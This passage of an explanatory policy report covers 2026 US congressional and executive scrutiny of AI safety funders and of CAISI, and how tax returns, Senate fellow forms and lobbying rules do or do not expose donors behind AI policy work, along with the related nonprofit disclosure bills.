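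A spokesperson for the Centre called it "a strictly independent organisation" and said it would cooperate with the authorities if required, according to FedScoop's *Sen. Ted Cruz takes aim at foreign influence on AI policy*. The Justice Department did not immediately tell FedScoop whether it would respond to Cruz. The letter did not legally require the Centre to do anything, so its immediate effects were bad publicity and perhaps some legal fees. Roten expected that such letters could lead the department to look harder at foreign-funded groups working on AI policy.

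This could matter to a few donors. Coefficient Giving's main backers are American, but Jaan Tallinn is Estonian and funds American groups that lobby. His money alone would not make them foreign agents, because they would also have to act for him or in his interests. But a group that gets most of its income from him and campaigns for one of his published priorities would have good reason to consult a lawyer.

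Cruz also objected to the Biden administration's agreement with Britain to cooperate on testing AI models. He said Congress had not asked for the agreement or been shown it. In July 2026, Transformer described the agreement as still in place, at least formally.

### Subpoenas and a request to the tax authorities

House Republicans have gone further with other nonprofits. The Ways and Means Committee, which writes tax law, asked for documents from the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental, which it connects to Neville Roy Singham, a billionaire based in Shanghai. All three refused, and the committee issued subpoenas in July 2026, according to RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026). The People's Forum and BreakThrough News accused the committee of McCarthyism and said the subpoenas violated the First Amendment, according to Dorgan's Fox News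 report, *Singham-linked nonprofits fight House subpoenas, accuse lawmakers of McCarthy-era ‘witch hunt’* (2026).

The inquiry reached AI in September. The committee's chairman, Jason Smith, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to investigate whether tax-exempt groups with Chinese ties had helped fund campaigns against data centres. They wrote, according to RedState's summary of their letter, that American advocacy groups had received $278 million from a network tied to Singham, which used shell companies and a donor-advised fund with no named donor. Moolenaar said groups that had broken the law should lose their tax exemption and could face prosecution.

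RedState, a conservative site that clearly sympathises with the chairmen, reports a fact that weakens their case. OpenAI had found accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write attacks on American data centres. The company said these accounts exploited existing disputes, and it did not describe ordinary opponents as foreign-directed.

The chairmen asked whether donor-advised funds or intermediary groups had concealed where money came from. Opposition to data centres is a different cause from AI safety, but the same question could be asked about the millions Horizon received from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation or METR's gifts from pooled funds. In September Kevin Bass called for a congressional investigation of METR's funding, but no committee has publicly opened one.

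### Collin Burns and Chris Fall

The executive branch can act more quickly by deciding who runs an office. In April 2026 the Commerce Department picked Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead CAISI. Transformer reports that the White House had him removed four days into the job. Officials asked him to resign after the White House realised he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report that MeriTalk summarised.

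*Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026), a milder account in the Daily Signal, reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else, and that an official thanked him for his willingness to serve. The accounts differ on whether he had started the job, but in all of them the department reversed its choice very quickly.

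The administration needed no investigation or special legal power to dismiss CAISI's director. Congress has never written CAISI into law, so no statute gives the director a fixed term or limits the grounds for dismissal.

The reported objection to Burns was his tie to a company. None of these accounts mentions a foundation, a fellowship or effective altruism as the reason. The objection seems to have been to Anthropic in particular, since Paul Christiano, who once led model alignment work at OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July.

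Some of Trump's allies group Anthropic with the philanthropists. In September a memo by a political adviser to Trump circulated in the White House, according to Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Scoop*. The adviser accused effective altruism of putting "foreigners over citizens, shrimp over families" and, under the heading "The Anthropic knot", tied the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and his family to the movement. The adviser does not work for the White House, so the memo is evidence of what people around the president think, not of an official decision.

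Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had been an Energy Department official in Trump's first term. He resigned after three months, and the Commerce Department confirmed his departure on 20 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, then became acting head of CAISI.

The turnover left a small office without settled leadership during a summer of serious AI incidents. It may also make recruiting from the private sector harder, because the Burns case suggests that experience at a leading AI company can count against a candidate. Some researchers will probably decide the job is not worth the risk.

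### CAISI's independence in November 2026

CAISI became less visible over the same months. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation. In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its model assessments. Transformer reports that the testing continued, but that the centre had little influence on the government's decision to impose export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. People close to the president made that decision.

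Not every Republican wanted this. In his June *CAISI Letter*, the North Carolina senator Budd (2026) argued that more research by the centre's experts would help American developers compete. He copied the letter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and White House chief of staff Susie Wiles.

In October The Information reported a plan to move three senior officials from the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, to the White House, where they would report to OSTP director Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

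Two former government officials said that by 8 November officials at the centre had been told to report informally to a White House office, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News. The centre was still formally part of the Commerce Department. It had no permanent director, and Congress had been asking since August why the reports had stopped.

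Critics of the arrangement fear that the White House could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to Trump could bring the centre more attention and money. Outsiders would struggle to notice any interference while the centre publishes nothing. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wanted nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do this work. Her organisation is poorly placed to make that argument, because it played a part in Eric Schmidt's funding of Biden officials.

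There is no public evidence that distrust of philanthropic funders caused any of these changes, but the changes may still make those funders more important. If the government's own testers cannot publish, Congress and the public have to rely more on the companies, Britain's institute and donor-funded evaluators such as METR. The safety documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable already list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found.

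### NSPM-7

The tax campaign began after the assassination of the conservative activist Charlie Kirk on 10 September 2025 and had nothing to do with AI. Vice President JD Vance and the White House aide Stephen Miller responded by promising to use the whole federal government against organisations they accused of inciting violence. On 25 September Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 7 (NSPM-7).

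The memorandum tells the FBI's terrorism task forces to investigate people and organisations behind political violence, including their funders, officers and employees. It attributes such violence to views including "anti-capitalism" and "extremism on migration, race, and gender", according to Mondaq's *Turning Powerful Post 9-11 Counterterrorism Tools Onto Domestic Policy Targets*. It also orders the head of the IRS to make sure no tax-exempt group is financing political violence, even indirectly, and to refer groups and their staff for prosecution where appropriate. Mondaq's *Policing Ideology Through The Tax Code?* calls this a departure from longstanding IRS policy and reports that Democratic-led states have passed laws to protect nonprofits.

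The IRS has acted on the memorandum. In November 2026 The New York Times described an internal IRS memo that mentioned at least four criminal investigations and the referral of tax-exempt groups for audit. The free-speech group FIRE stresses in *IRS investigations raise new concerns about policing political speech* that nobody outside the government knows who the targets are and that some cases may involve real crimes.

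### The reported Treasury plan and section 7217

A broader review of left-leaning groups is so far only a reported plan. On 27 August 2026 the New York Post, citing three unnamed sources, wrote that Bessent's closest advisers were drafting a "blueprint" for revoking tax exemptions. The Post named the Open Society Foundations, the Southern Poverty Law Center and the Council on American-Islamic Relations. Officials had also looked at groups that campaign against large companies, including MediaJustice and the anti-Amazon Athena Coalition, according to Newsbomb's *Τραμπ*, a Greek summary of the story. An Open Society spokesperson said that threatening any nonprofit's tax status for political reasons would be illegal.

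Bessent confirmed part of this in July, when he said the Treasury was examining "where tax-exempt status has been exploited" and which charities had become channels for foreign influence. He did not name any groups.

Two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Raphael Warnock, answered the Post's report with a letter that the Senate Finance Committee (2026) published. Their main objection rests on section 7217 of the tax code, which bars senior executive branch officials from asking the IRS, directly or indirectly, to start or stop an audit or other investigation of a particular taxpayer. IRS employees must report any such request to an inspector general, and an official who wilfully breaks the rule can go to prison for up to five years.

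Section 7217 covers requests to audit a "particular taxpayer", so Treasury officials could probably write general criteria for examining charities, but they could not ask the IRS to audit Open Society. The Post's story contains both criteria and names, so the blueprint itself would help show whether it complies with the law. The senators asked for a copy. They also asked whether Bessent was relying on an exception for written requests that follow from a change in tax policy, and whether Treasury officials had seen confidential tax records, which section 6103 restricts. They wanted to know whether Bessent had recused himself from decisions about Open Society, because he spent years at Soros Fund Management and was its chief investment officer.

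Frank Bisignano, the IRS's chief executive, testified earlier in the year, before the Post's report, that the agency had "never" acted on Trump's statements about his opponents. His testimony does not cover requests from the Treasury.

A second reported plan would avoid an audit. In early November The Wall Street Journal wrote that officials had spent months on an executive order under section 501(p) of the tax code. The order would let the president suspend a group's tax exemption immediately by linking it to terrorism, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump weighs executive order targeting nonprofits over alleged terrorist ties*. Executive Watch's *Trump Eyes an Executive Order to Brand Nonprofits as Terrorist Organizations* (2026) notes that the White House had denied in April that any such order was being prepared. The draft was unfinished and unsigned, and its possible targets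 were unclear. Federal agencies such as the Treasury, rather than the White House, have already designated nine organisations as having terrorist ties, according to The New Republic's *Trump Plans to Accuse Nonprofits of Having Terrorist Ties*.

A plan can harm the groups it names even if it never goes ahead. Samuel Handwerger, who teaches tax policy at the University of Maryland, ranked the dangers for the New York Post. He put banks dropping the groups first, then nervous donors, then the cost of an IRS examination, with the loss of tax exemption "a distant fourth". This is one expert's estimate, and no count of lost accounts or donations is readily available, but it explains why a foundation might become more cautious about its grants before the IRS has contacted it.

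Some conservatives oppose the campaign too. In Homeland Security News Wire's *An Ideologically Driven Plan to Target Nonprofits?*, Walter Olson of the libertarian Cato Institute called the reported plan "dangerous and constitutionally suspect." He noted that Lawson Bader, who runs the conservative DonorsTrust, had publicly opposed investigating Open Society and Ford without evidence of a crime. Bader later appeared on a Cato panel with John Palfrey of the MacArthur Foundation. They worry that a future Democratic administration could use the same powers against conservative donors.

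### Whether any AI safety funder is a target

Open Society, which joined the 2023 pledge with Kamala Harris, comes closest. But the accounts of the Treasury plan describe its spending on diversity, climate lawsuits and migrants, and do not mention AI. They also do not name Ford, MacArthur, Omidyar, Coefficient Giving, Tallinn's fund or the Future of Life Institute.

No official inquiry into a catastrophic-risk funder is publicly known. IRS cases are secret, so nobody can rule one out, but a task force on political violence would be unlikely to start with grants for AI research.

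So far these funders have mostly faced insults from officials and Trump's allies. Many of them are tied to the effective altruism movement, which claims to be coping well. Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, said "We're on an up right now" and pointed to attendance at a conference in New York in October, according to Khaleej Times' *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Conference attendance is weak evidence of whether donors or government offices have become more reluctant to work with the movement.

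### How the Biden administration chose its partners

The Biden administration also favoured some partners. The ten foundations that Harris announced in 2023 included no conservative ones and no catastrophic-risk funders. NSF, however, worked with Open Philanthropy as well as with Ford and its partners, and AISI's consortium included the Centre for the Governance of AI and METR.

These lists name the participants but not everyone who was invited. A conservative foundation missing from them may not have been invited, may have declined, or may have had no AI programme to contribute. Congress also had its own guests, including the Centre, which spoke at a Senate forum rather than a White House event. The lists support a complaint that the partners leaned one way, but they are weak evidence of deliberate exclusion.

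Trump has instead chosen AI companies as partners. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reported that he announced the force days after meeting with the heads of the largest AI companies. Six companies signed his safety accord. Critics who accused Biden of listening to friendly foundations could fairly make the same complaint about Trump and friendly companies.

The two administrations differ more in how they treat the groups they did not choose. A foundation that Harris left out lost only some publicity, while a group under investigation may lose its money, staff and tax exemption. Those possible losses raise constitutional questions that leaving a group off an invitation list usually does not.

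### What the November elections change

On 3 November, Democrats won at least 258 House seats and a 56-member Senate majority, counting two independents who sit with them, according to Outlook India's *A Third Impeachment?*. When they take over on 3 January 2027, Smith, Moolenaar and Cruz will lose control of committee agendas and subpoenas. House subpoenas normally expire with the Congress that issued them, so the dispute with the groups tied to Singham may end without a ruling on their First Amendment claim.

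Investigators will probably turn to the administration. Democrats are preparing inquiries into the Treasury and the IRS, according to a Politico report cited in Hindustan Times' *Trump's tariffs, healthcare cuts face fresh scrutiny after Democrats' election sweep*. Wyden is already the senior Democrat on the Senate Finance Committee, so he could repeat the questions he asked in September, this time with subpoenas. On AI, Democrats may start with the companies. In August, dozens of public-interest and progressive groups asked Congress to investigate the OpenAI attack on Hugging Face. FedScoop's *Public interest coalition urges Congress to investigate OpenAI, Hugging Face hack* described the request as a preview of what Democrats might do with a majority.

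AI safety groups should not assume the questions will stop. Democrats helped write the House Science Committee's letter about NIST and outside research, and Republicans can still send letters even in the minority, as Cruz did in 2024.

Passing new laws will be harder than opening inquiries. In September Representatives Lloyd Doggett and Terri Sewell introduced a bill to stop the IRS from revoking tax exemptions "without evidence and without a fair process", according to Common Dreams' *'Tomorrow, It Could Be Any of Us'*. The bill would need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and then Trump's signature.

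Trump has also made congressional inquiries harder. On 20 November he ordered federal contractors to tell the White House when Congress asks about their government work, and to follow its instructions on withholding communications it considers privileged. Contractors that refuse could lose their contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Jr.'s Investment Firm Faces Expanded Probe*. Representative Jamie Raskin, the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, called the order unlawful. RAND does much of its work under federal contracts, so the order could apply if a committee asked what advice RAND had given an agency on AI. It would be less likely to cover a foundation without government contracts.

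## What the law makes public and what it leaves hidden

A congressional committee can subpoena a nonprofit's accounts, but reporters, officials and voters have to rely on public records. Lawmakers required those records at different times, to collect tax, regulate lobbyists and police conflicts of interest, so they are hard to combine.

Suppose an American donor gave $1 million to a private foundation in January 2025. That month, the foundation granted all of it to a public charity that works on AI policy. The charity used the money to fund a fellow in a Senate office and a researcher who briefed a federal agency. Both organisations keep their accounts by calendar year.

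| Step | Record | Who can see it | Latest lawful date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donor pays the foundation | Donor list in the foundation's tax return | Anyone | 16 November 2026 |
| Foundation pays the charity | Grant list in the same return | Anyone | 16 November 2026 |
| Charity reports the income | Donor list in the charity's tax return | The IRS; the public can see amounts but not names | 16 November 2026 |
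| Charity pays the fellow | Report by the supervising senator | Anyone, through the Senate Office of Public Records | About five weeks after the fellow starts |
| Researcher briefs the agency | Usually nothing published | Agency staff, and anyone who gets the papers through a records request | None |

### The foundation's return

Private foundations file Form 990-PF with the IRS every year. They list the recipient, purpose and amount of each grant they paid, and attach a Schedule B that names anyone who gave them $5,000 or more. Most tax-exempt organisations can keep their donors' names from the public, but private foundations cannot, according to the IRS's *Public disclosure and availability of exempt organizations returns and applications*. Anyone can therefore eventually learn who these donors were and who received the foundation's grants.

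A donor to a private foundation can still avoid being named by giving through a company, because the foundation then lists the company instead. An organization with "foundation" in its name may also be a public charity, which can keep its contributors private. Lightcone Foundation, the Future of Life Institute's main donor in 2025, must name its own contributors only if it is a private foundation under tax law.

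The return can also arrive long after the grant. A foundation that uses the calendar year reports a January 2025 grant in its 2025 return, which is due on 15 May 2026. An automatic six-month extension moves the deadline to Monday 16 November, because the 15th is a Sunday. A grant made on 1 January 2025 can therefore stay off the public returns for about 22 and a half months.

The foundation should provide the return immediately to anyone who asks in person, but has 30 days to answer a written request. A reader who wrote on the day of filing might wait until 16 December 2026, almost two years after the grant. No other accounting year would make the wait for a January grant longer. If the foundation's year ended in June, for example, the extended deadline would be 15 May 2026. The IRS also puts electronically filed returns online, but has no fixed deadline for doing so.

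Policy can change a great deal before a foundation has to report a grant. President Biden signed his executive order on AI in October 2023, the same month that Open Philanthropy made one of its grants to RAND. A foundation whose tax year is the calendar year did not have to report a grant from that month until 15 November 2024, ten days after the next presidential election.

### The charity's return

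The charity files Form 990 on the same timetable. It attaches a Schedule B listing donors who gave at least $5,000 (or, at many charities, 2 percent of all contributions if that is more). The IRS does not require the charity to disclose these donors' names and addresses, so the public copy leaves them out, and a reader would see that somebody gave $1 million but not who.

In this example, a researcher can easily recover the missing name by searching foundations' returns for the charity's name, because the foundation had to list the charity among its grants. The confidentiality of Form 990 therefore does little to hide foundations and mainly protects individuals, companies and other public charities.

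Neither return shows that the $1 million paid for the fellow and the researcher. The charity reports its total spending on salaries and the pay of its leaders and best-paid employees, and describes its main programmes. If it also had $4 million from other donors, outsiders couldn't tell whose money went to the Senate office unless the foundation had listed "AI fellowship" or something similar as the purpose of its grant.

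### Where the donor's name disappears

The trail in the example survives because the donor used a private foundation. Most other routes break it.

If the donor had used a donor-advised fund, the charity that manages the fund would list its grant to the AI charity but not the account it came from, as with the Silicon Valley Community Foundation's grants to Horizon. The managing charity reports only the number of accounts and the total amounts paid into and out of them. Private foundations may also give to donor-advised funds. The foundation's return then names its donor and the fund's manager, but no public record connects the foundation or its donor to the AI charity. Federal law sets no deadline for the fund to pay the money out, so the delay could be much longer than two years.

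Adding an ordinary public charity between the foundation and the final grantee has a similar effect. The foundation lists its grant to the charity, and the charity lists its grants to others, but the names of the charity's donors stay private. If a fund pools money from fifty donors and gives it to thirty grantees, a reader can't tell which donors funded which grantees.

A 501(c)(4) group offers donors the most privacy. Since 2020 these groups have not had to give their donors' names even to the IRS, though they must keep them on file. A super PAC must name a 501(c)(4) group that gives it money, but not that group's donors. Transformer argues that this privacy is easier to defend for educational events and polling than for money that goes on to super PACs, as some of Public First Action's does.

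### The fellow in the Senate

Senators must report anyone, such as a fellow, who works for them while paid from outside the government. The rule applies to people who work at least eight hours a week for more than four weeks, according to the Senate Select Committee on Ethics' *Supervisor's Report on Individuals Who Perform Senate Services* (2025). Senators must file the first report within a week of the fellow meeting that threshold, then one every quarter and another when the fellow leaves. Each report gives the fellow's name, office, hours, pay and "sponsoring service or organization".

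The Senate's paperwork is much faster than a tax return, but it omits both the foundation and the donor because the correct entry for the sponsor is the charity. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), the watchdog group that wanted to keep fellows from working on their funders' issues, describes one such case in *Congress (Still) Fails to Enforce Ethics Rules for Fellows*. An institute for Asian Pacific American political representation had four fellows in Congress between 2017 and 2018. Their reports correctly named the institute, whose fellowship sponsors included Coca-Cola, Wells Fargo and the American Petroleum Institute. No rule required the institute or its fellows to identify those sponsors to the Senate.

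Many offices did not file the forms properly, or at all. POGO examined 442 reports from April 2016 to July 2018 and found that about 14 percent omitted the source of the pay. A second required form is a promise to follow the Senate's code of conduct. POGO compared Senate records with a list of 230 Senate placements that the American Association for the Advancement of Science had arranged between 2008 and 2018. Only 42 percent of those fellows had submitted at least one of the two forms, and 30 percent had submitted both.

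Those figures are eight years old, and compliance may have improved. At the time, the forms were not online, so readers had to visit the records office. The House had no reporting requirement, so a fellow on the House Science Committee would have left no comparable record.

Fellows must also disclose their personal finances if their salary meets a threshold, which was $132,552 in 2021 (Senate Select Committee on Ethics, 2021) and has risen since. An ordinary Horizon fellow earning $130,000 would fall below it, while a senior fellow earning $190,000 or more would have to file.

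These records are most useful when combined with another source. In 2016 Senator Lisa Murkowski thanked several staff by name for their work on an energy bill. Senate forms showed that one of them was a fellow paid $60,000 by the American Nuclear Society, which had endorsed the bill. POGO needed both the form and Murkowski's thanks to link the society's payment to work on the bill.

### The researcher's briefing

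The researcher's work is harder to trace, although several laws seem as if they should cover it.

The Lobbying Disclosure Act requires an organisation to register if it employs a lobbyist and spends more than $16,000 on lobbying in a quarter. Someone counts as a lobbyist only if they make more than one lobbying contact and spend at least a fifth of their working time on lobbying over three months. Contact with an executive agency counts only if the official is senior or politically appointed, so a briefing for CAISI's technical staff would probably fall outside the Act. Within 20 days of each quarter's end, registered organisations must report the issues and bills they lobbied on, the agencies and houses of Congress they contacted, and a rounded total of what they spent. They must name an outside organisation that pays for the lobbying only if it also takes an active part in planning or controlling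 that work, so a foundation that gives general support and takes no such part would not be named.

House rules require researchers who testify before a committee to file a disclosure form, which the committee publishes no later than a day after the hearing. Witnesses must list recent federal grants and contracts on the hearing's subject, as well as money from foreign governments, but not private grants. RAND's Jason Matheny and CSET's Dewey Murdick therefore did not have to mention Open Philanthropy on their forms when they testified about AI in June 2023. No such rule applies to all Senate committees.

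**Advisory committees.** When an agency sets up a committee with outside members to give it collective advice, the Federal Advisory Committee Act generally requires balanced membership, public notice, open meetings and published minutes. The Act does not cover a researcher giving personal advice, a series of separate meetings with several researchers, or groups that advise Congress. Some committee members must disclose their finances, but usually on a confidential form that only ethics officials read.

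USAspending.gov, the government's public record of its grants and contracts, shows money the government pays out, including many payments that recipients pass on to others. In the example, private money pays for advice to the government, so the payment does not appear in the database.

The remaining option is the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask an agency for the researcher's slides and emails. The agency is supposed to decide within 20 working days, though complicated requests often take far longer, and it may withhold material that reflects its internal deliberations. The requester also has to know or guess that the briefing took place. A requester could use the same law to get the agreement for a fellow placed in an agency under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, but the law does not apply to Congress.

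### What some funders publish anyway

US law does not require individuals to publish their gifts to charity, but Jaan Tallinn publishes an annual tally of his. His Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes the results of its grant rounds. Coefficient Giving maintains an online grants database and has explained its reasoning for some grants.

Funders' own explanations of their grants can be more useful than the tax returns. A private foundation has to give the purpose of a grant, but "general support" is enough. Open Philanthropy itself disclosed that Matheny could spend several of its gifts to RAND at his discretion, which matters far more to a reader than the amount.

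Voluntary publication can also be much quicker. Coefficient Giving reported its AI commitments for August 2026 before the end of that year. A foundation that pays a grant that month can wait until 15 November 2027 to report it to the IRS.

However, a funder that publishes by choice can decide what to leave out. In 2023 Open Philanthropy would not give Politico a full total for Horizon, and METR names many of its donors without amounts. Outsiders can check for such omissions using tax returns, which show that Good Ventures gave RAND more in 2023 and 2024 than the combined AI and biosecurity grants listed on the funders' own pages.

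### The case against wider disclosure

The legal argument for donor privacy comes from the civil rights movement. In 1956 Alabama's attorney general sued the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP) for operating in the state without registering as an out-of-state corporation. A state court ordered the NAACP to hand over records, including its members' names and addresses. The NAACP produced almost everything else but refused to identify its ordinary members, and the court fined it $100,000 for contempt.

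The Supreme Court ruled unanimously for the NAACP in *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958). The Court reasoned that people often need privacy to join a group with unpopular views, so forced disclosure can restrict their freedom of association as effectively as a ban. The NAACP had shown that members identified in the past had lost jobs and faced threats. It did not matter that the threats came from private citizens, because they could act only once the state had revealed the names. Alabama therefore needed a strong reason for demanding the membership list, but the names had little to do with whether the NAACP should have registered.

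In *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021), the Court extended this protection to donors who had not individually shown that they faced a threat. California required charities that raised money in the state to give their full Schedule B to its attorney general. The state said it needed the names to investigate fraud and promised to keep them confidential. But it rarely used them for investigations, and it had accidentally posted nearly 2,000 of the forms on its website.

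The Court struck down the requirement by six votes to three. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a disclosure rule must serve an important government interest and be narrowly tailored to it. California was collecting sensitive information from tens of thousands of charities when it could have asked only those it suspected. Justice Sonia Sotomayor objected in dissent that the Court had thrown out the rule for every charity even though most had given no evidence that their donors would suffer.

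The plaintiffs were conservative groups, but the American Civil Liberties Union and the NAACP's former legal arm supported them. Their support has made more sense since 2025, when President Trump ordered investigations of the funders of groups he associates with political violence. Liberal donors who trusted the government with donor lists in 2021 now have good reason to be less confident.

Federal law requires universities to report gifts and contracts worth $250,000 or more a year from one foreign source. According to National Law Review's *Section 117 Enforcement for Colleges and Universities*, the Education Department published the names of 92 such sources in July 2026. The Association of American Universities sued on 1 October because the government had assured universities that it would not release donors' identities. That day, a court blocked the publication of more names reported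 by the association's members, in an order that was to expire on 29 October unless the court extended it. Whatever the outcome, the dispute has shown donors that the government may not keep a promise of confidentiality.

This argument is weakest for the largest AI funders. Dustin Moskovitz is already known as one, and he can afford lawyers and security. The argument is stronger for an engineer at an AI company who gives $6,000 to a group campaigning for tighter rules on that company. OpenAI has already used subpoenas to demand information about its critics' backers, and an employer could learn who those backers are from a public list.

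### The case for it

Supporters of disclosure usually begin by arguing that a donor who deducts a gift pays less tax, so other taxpayers bear part of the cost. In CBS News' *Republicans spent years targeting progressive dark money*, Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, says charities face broad disclosure rules partly because they get public support through tax benefits. This argument justifies charities' Form 990 disclosures well, but it applies less easily to 501(c)(4) groups because their donors get no deduction.

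Another argument for disclosure is that readers need to know who paid for advice before they can judge it. The funding does not make the advice wrong, but a congressional aide who learns that one donor supports four of the five experts at a briefing may look for another expert whom that donor does not fund. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about elections in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which allowed unlimited corporate election spending. Eight of the nine justices upheld disclosure rules in that case because voters benefit from knowing who is speaking.

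The argument that has moved Congress most concerns foreign money. The House Ways and Means Committee's *H.R. 9772, Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026) explains that charities and similar groups do not have to reveal whether foreigners fund them. Foreigners may not give to political committees, but they can give to a tax-exempt group that later does, and outsiders cannot tell that this has happened. Foreign-agent registration would not reliably expose the gift either. In *Chairman Smith Opening Statement*, the committee's chairman, Jason Smith, said foreign donors can give with the "comfort of knowing that their donation will never be made public". This is true of gifts to most nonprofits, but private foundations must name their donors, including foreign ones.

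One possible compromise is to publish only the names of people who gave an organisation more than a high threshold, such as $100,000. This would identify the donor in the example but not the engineer. It would also answer part of the objection in *Bonta*, that California's rule collected too much information. A court might still strike it down, but the justices noted that federal tax collection and tax exemption could raise different questions from California's demand.

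### The February hearing

On 10 February 2026, the House Ways and Means Committee held a hearing on foreign money in American nonprofits. Jewish Insider's *Foreign funding of U.S. nonprofits takes center stage at House hearing* reports that Republican and Democratic witnesses agreed that Form 990 needed to change, but wanted different changes.

Scott Walter, a Republican witness who runs the conservative Capital Research Center, proposed that charities always give a grantee's tax identification number, say whether they accept foreign money, and list the outside projects they host. Such hosting, known as fiscal sponsorship, lets a project without its own tax exemption raise money through an established charity.

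Robert Weissman, a Democratic witness from the consumer group Public Citizen, supported the Disclose Act, a 2023 bill that would require groups spending money on elections to name donors of $10,000 or more. He thought the parties could agree if they stopped singling out organisations for their politics. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, said he would "love to be participating" in reforming Form 990, but was equally worried about anonymous money in the 2024 election.

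The proposal most relevant to AI funding came from Bruce Dubinsky, a forensic accountant, who wanted organisations to state whether they know the "ultimate beneficial owner" behind contributions above some threshold. In the example, the charity would have to look past the foundation to the person who first gave the $1 million. A pooled fund would have to answer the same question about its own donors. Dubinsky mainly intended the information for the IRS and opposed its use for political purposes, so his proposal might not make anything public.

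The Treasury took up the subject in the spring and announced that it would revise Form 990. The accounting firm EY (2026) traces the plan to the hearings but notes that the Treasury did not specify the new questions. It promised to publish draft rules for comment first, and no draft is readily available. The plan covers foreign donations, government grants and fiscal sponsorship, none of which appears in the example. Experts told the Jewish charity news site eJewishPhilanthropy that funders would still be able to hide their donations, according to eJewishPhilanthropy's *What do looming changes to 990 Forms mean for nonprofits?*

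### The July bills

The agreement did not last. On 22 July the committee approved four bills, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. One concerns religious organisations' tax exemptions. The other three deal with money:

- **The Foreign Funding Transparency Act (H.R. 9772)** would make tax-exempt organisations report the total they received from foreign nationals, with separate figures for countries of concern such as China and Russia.
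- **The Stopping Foreign Influence in Elections Act (H.R. 9771)** would penalise organisations that take foreign money and then, within two years, give to a political committee or a 501(c)(4) group.
- **The Fiscal Sponsorship Transparency Act (H.R. 9721)** would make charities report the projects they host, including the amounts, dates and people in charge.

The House Ways and Means Committee's announcement, *Ways & Means Committee Approves Legislation Boosting Transparency & Accountability* (2026), says the package requires organisations to "publicly disclose the foreign donations they receive". H.R. 9772 requires only totals, not a list of donors. It covers organisations with at least $200,000 in yearly receipts or $500,000 in assets, and lets them rely on donors' own statements of nationality, according to EY's *House Ways and Means Committee advances legislation on exempt-organization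 transparency* (2026).

None of the bills would have revealed anything new about the American donor in the example. If the donor had been Tallinn, who is Estonian, H.R. 9772 would have required the foundation to report $1 million in foreign money. But a reader could already learn more from the foundation's Schedule B, which has to name him.

The charity might not have to report foreign money that came through an American foundation. The bill classifies a donor organisation by the country under whose law it was set up, so the foundation's grant would appear to count as American even if a foreigner supplied every dollar. If Tallinn gave to the charity directly, the bill would let the public see a foreign total of $1 million where the present return shows an unnamed contribution. The total would still not identify him or Estonia.

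H.R. 9771 would affect conduct more than disclosure. It would not apply when a charity pays a fellow or a researcher. But according to EY, a charity that took money directly from Tallinn and gave $50,000 to a 501(c)(4) group the next year would owe a $50,000 tax and, for a first offence, a $100,000 penalty. For a third offence, it would also lose its tax exemption for two years. Independent Sector, a coalition of charities and foundations, objects in *House Committee Advances Nonprofit Bills in Partisan Markup* that one foreign gift could keep a charity out of any lobbying coalition organised as a 501(c)(4). This would affect AI safety groups more than most, because Tallinn is one of their largest donors.

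Independent Sector also objects that H.R. 9772 would require charities to ask every donor about citizenship, which could put some people off giving. It thinks the totals would be of little use to the IRS but helpful to anyone who wanted to attack a group for having foreign support. That seems right as far as it goes, because the public would learn from a total that an organisation has foreign money, but not whether it came from a hostile government or an individual Canadian donor.

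If the researcher worked for a project that the charity hosted, the fiscal sponsorship bill would require the charity to disclose the project, its principal officer and the money made available to it, but not the project's donors. The bill could also expose some of the administration's own arrangements. Lloyd Mayer, a law professor at Notre Dame, told CBS News that the National Park Foundation would probably have to report details of Freedom 250, the project behind Trump's celebrations of the country's 250th anniversary.

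The committee formally sent H.R. 9772 to the full House on 27 August, according to the U.S. House of Representatives' *Foreign Funding Transparency Act* (2026). No record of a floor vote is readily available. Any of the bills not enacted before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and Independent Sector had already doubted that they could pass the House, let alone get 60 votes in the Senate. Democrats could instead revive the Disclose Act, but it would not cover the charity in the example, which cannot lawfully spend money to elect candidates. The Treasury can change Form 990 without Congress, so its revision is more likely to survive the change of majority.

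## Ways to manage a partnership with an outside funder

Disclosure laws mostly inform the public after a partnership has begun. An agency can also set conditions before it accepts a donor's help, usually without waiting for Congress. Agencies working in fields other than AI have tried many of these conditions, and a failure in medical research shows why it matters to set them beforehand.

### The alcohol trial at the NIH

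The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the federal agency for medical research, has a charitable foundation that raises private money for its work. Congress authorised it in 1990 and a similar foundation for the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 1992. A company can support a study through such a foundation without paying the agency directly, and the foundation's job is to keep the company and the agency separate.

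NIH's alcohol institute expected to pay $20 million over ten years for a trial of whether moderate daily drinking improves health, and private donations would cover another $67.7 million, according to MDedge, a medical news site. The private money came from alcohol companies. The trial began enrolling people in February 2018, and NIH cancelled it that June.

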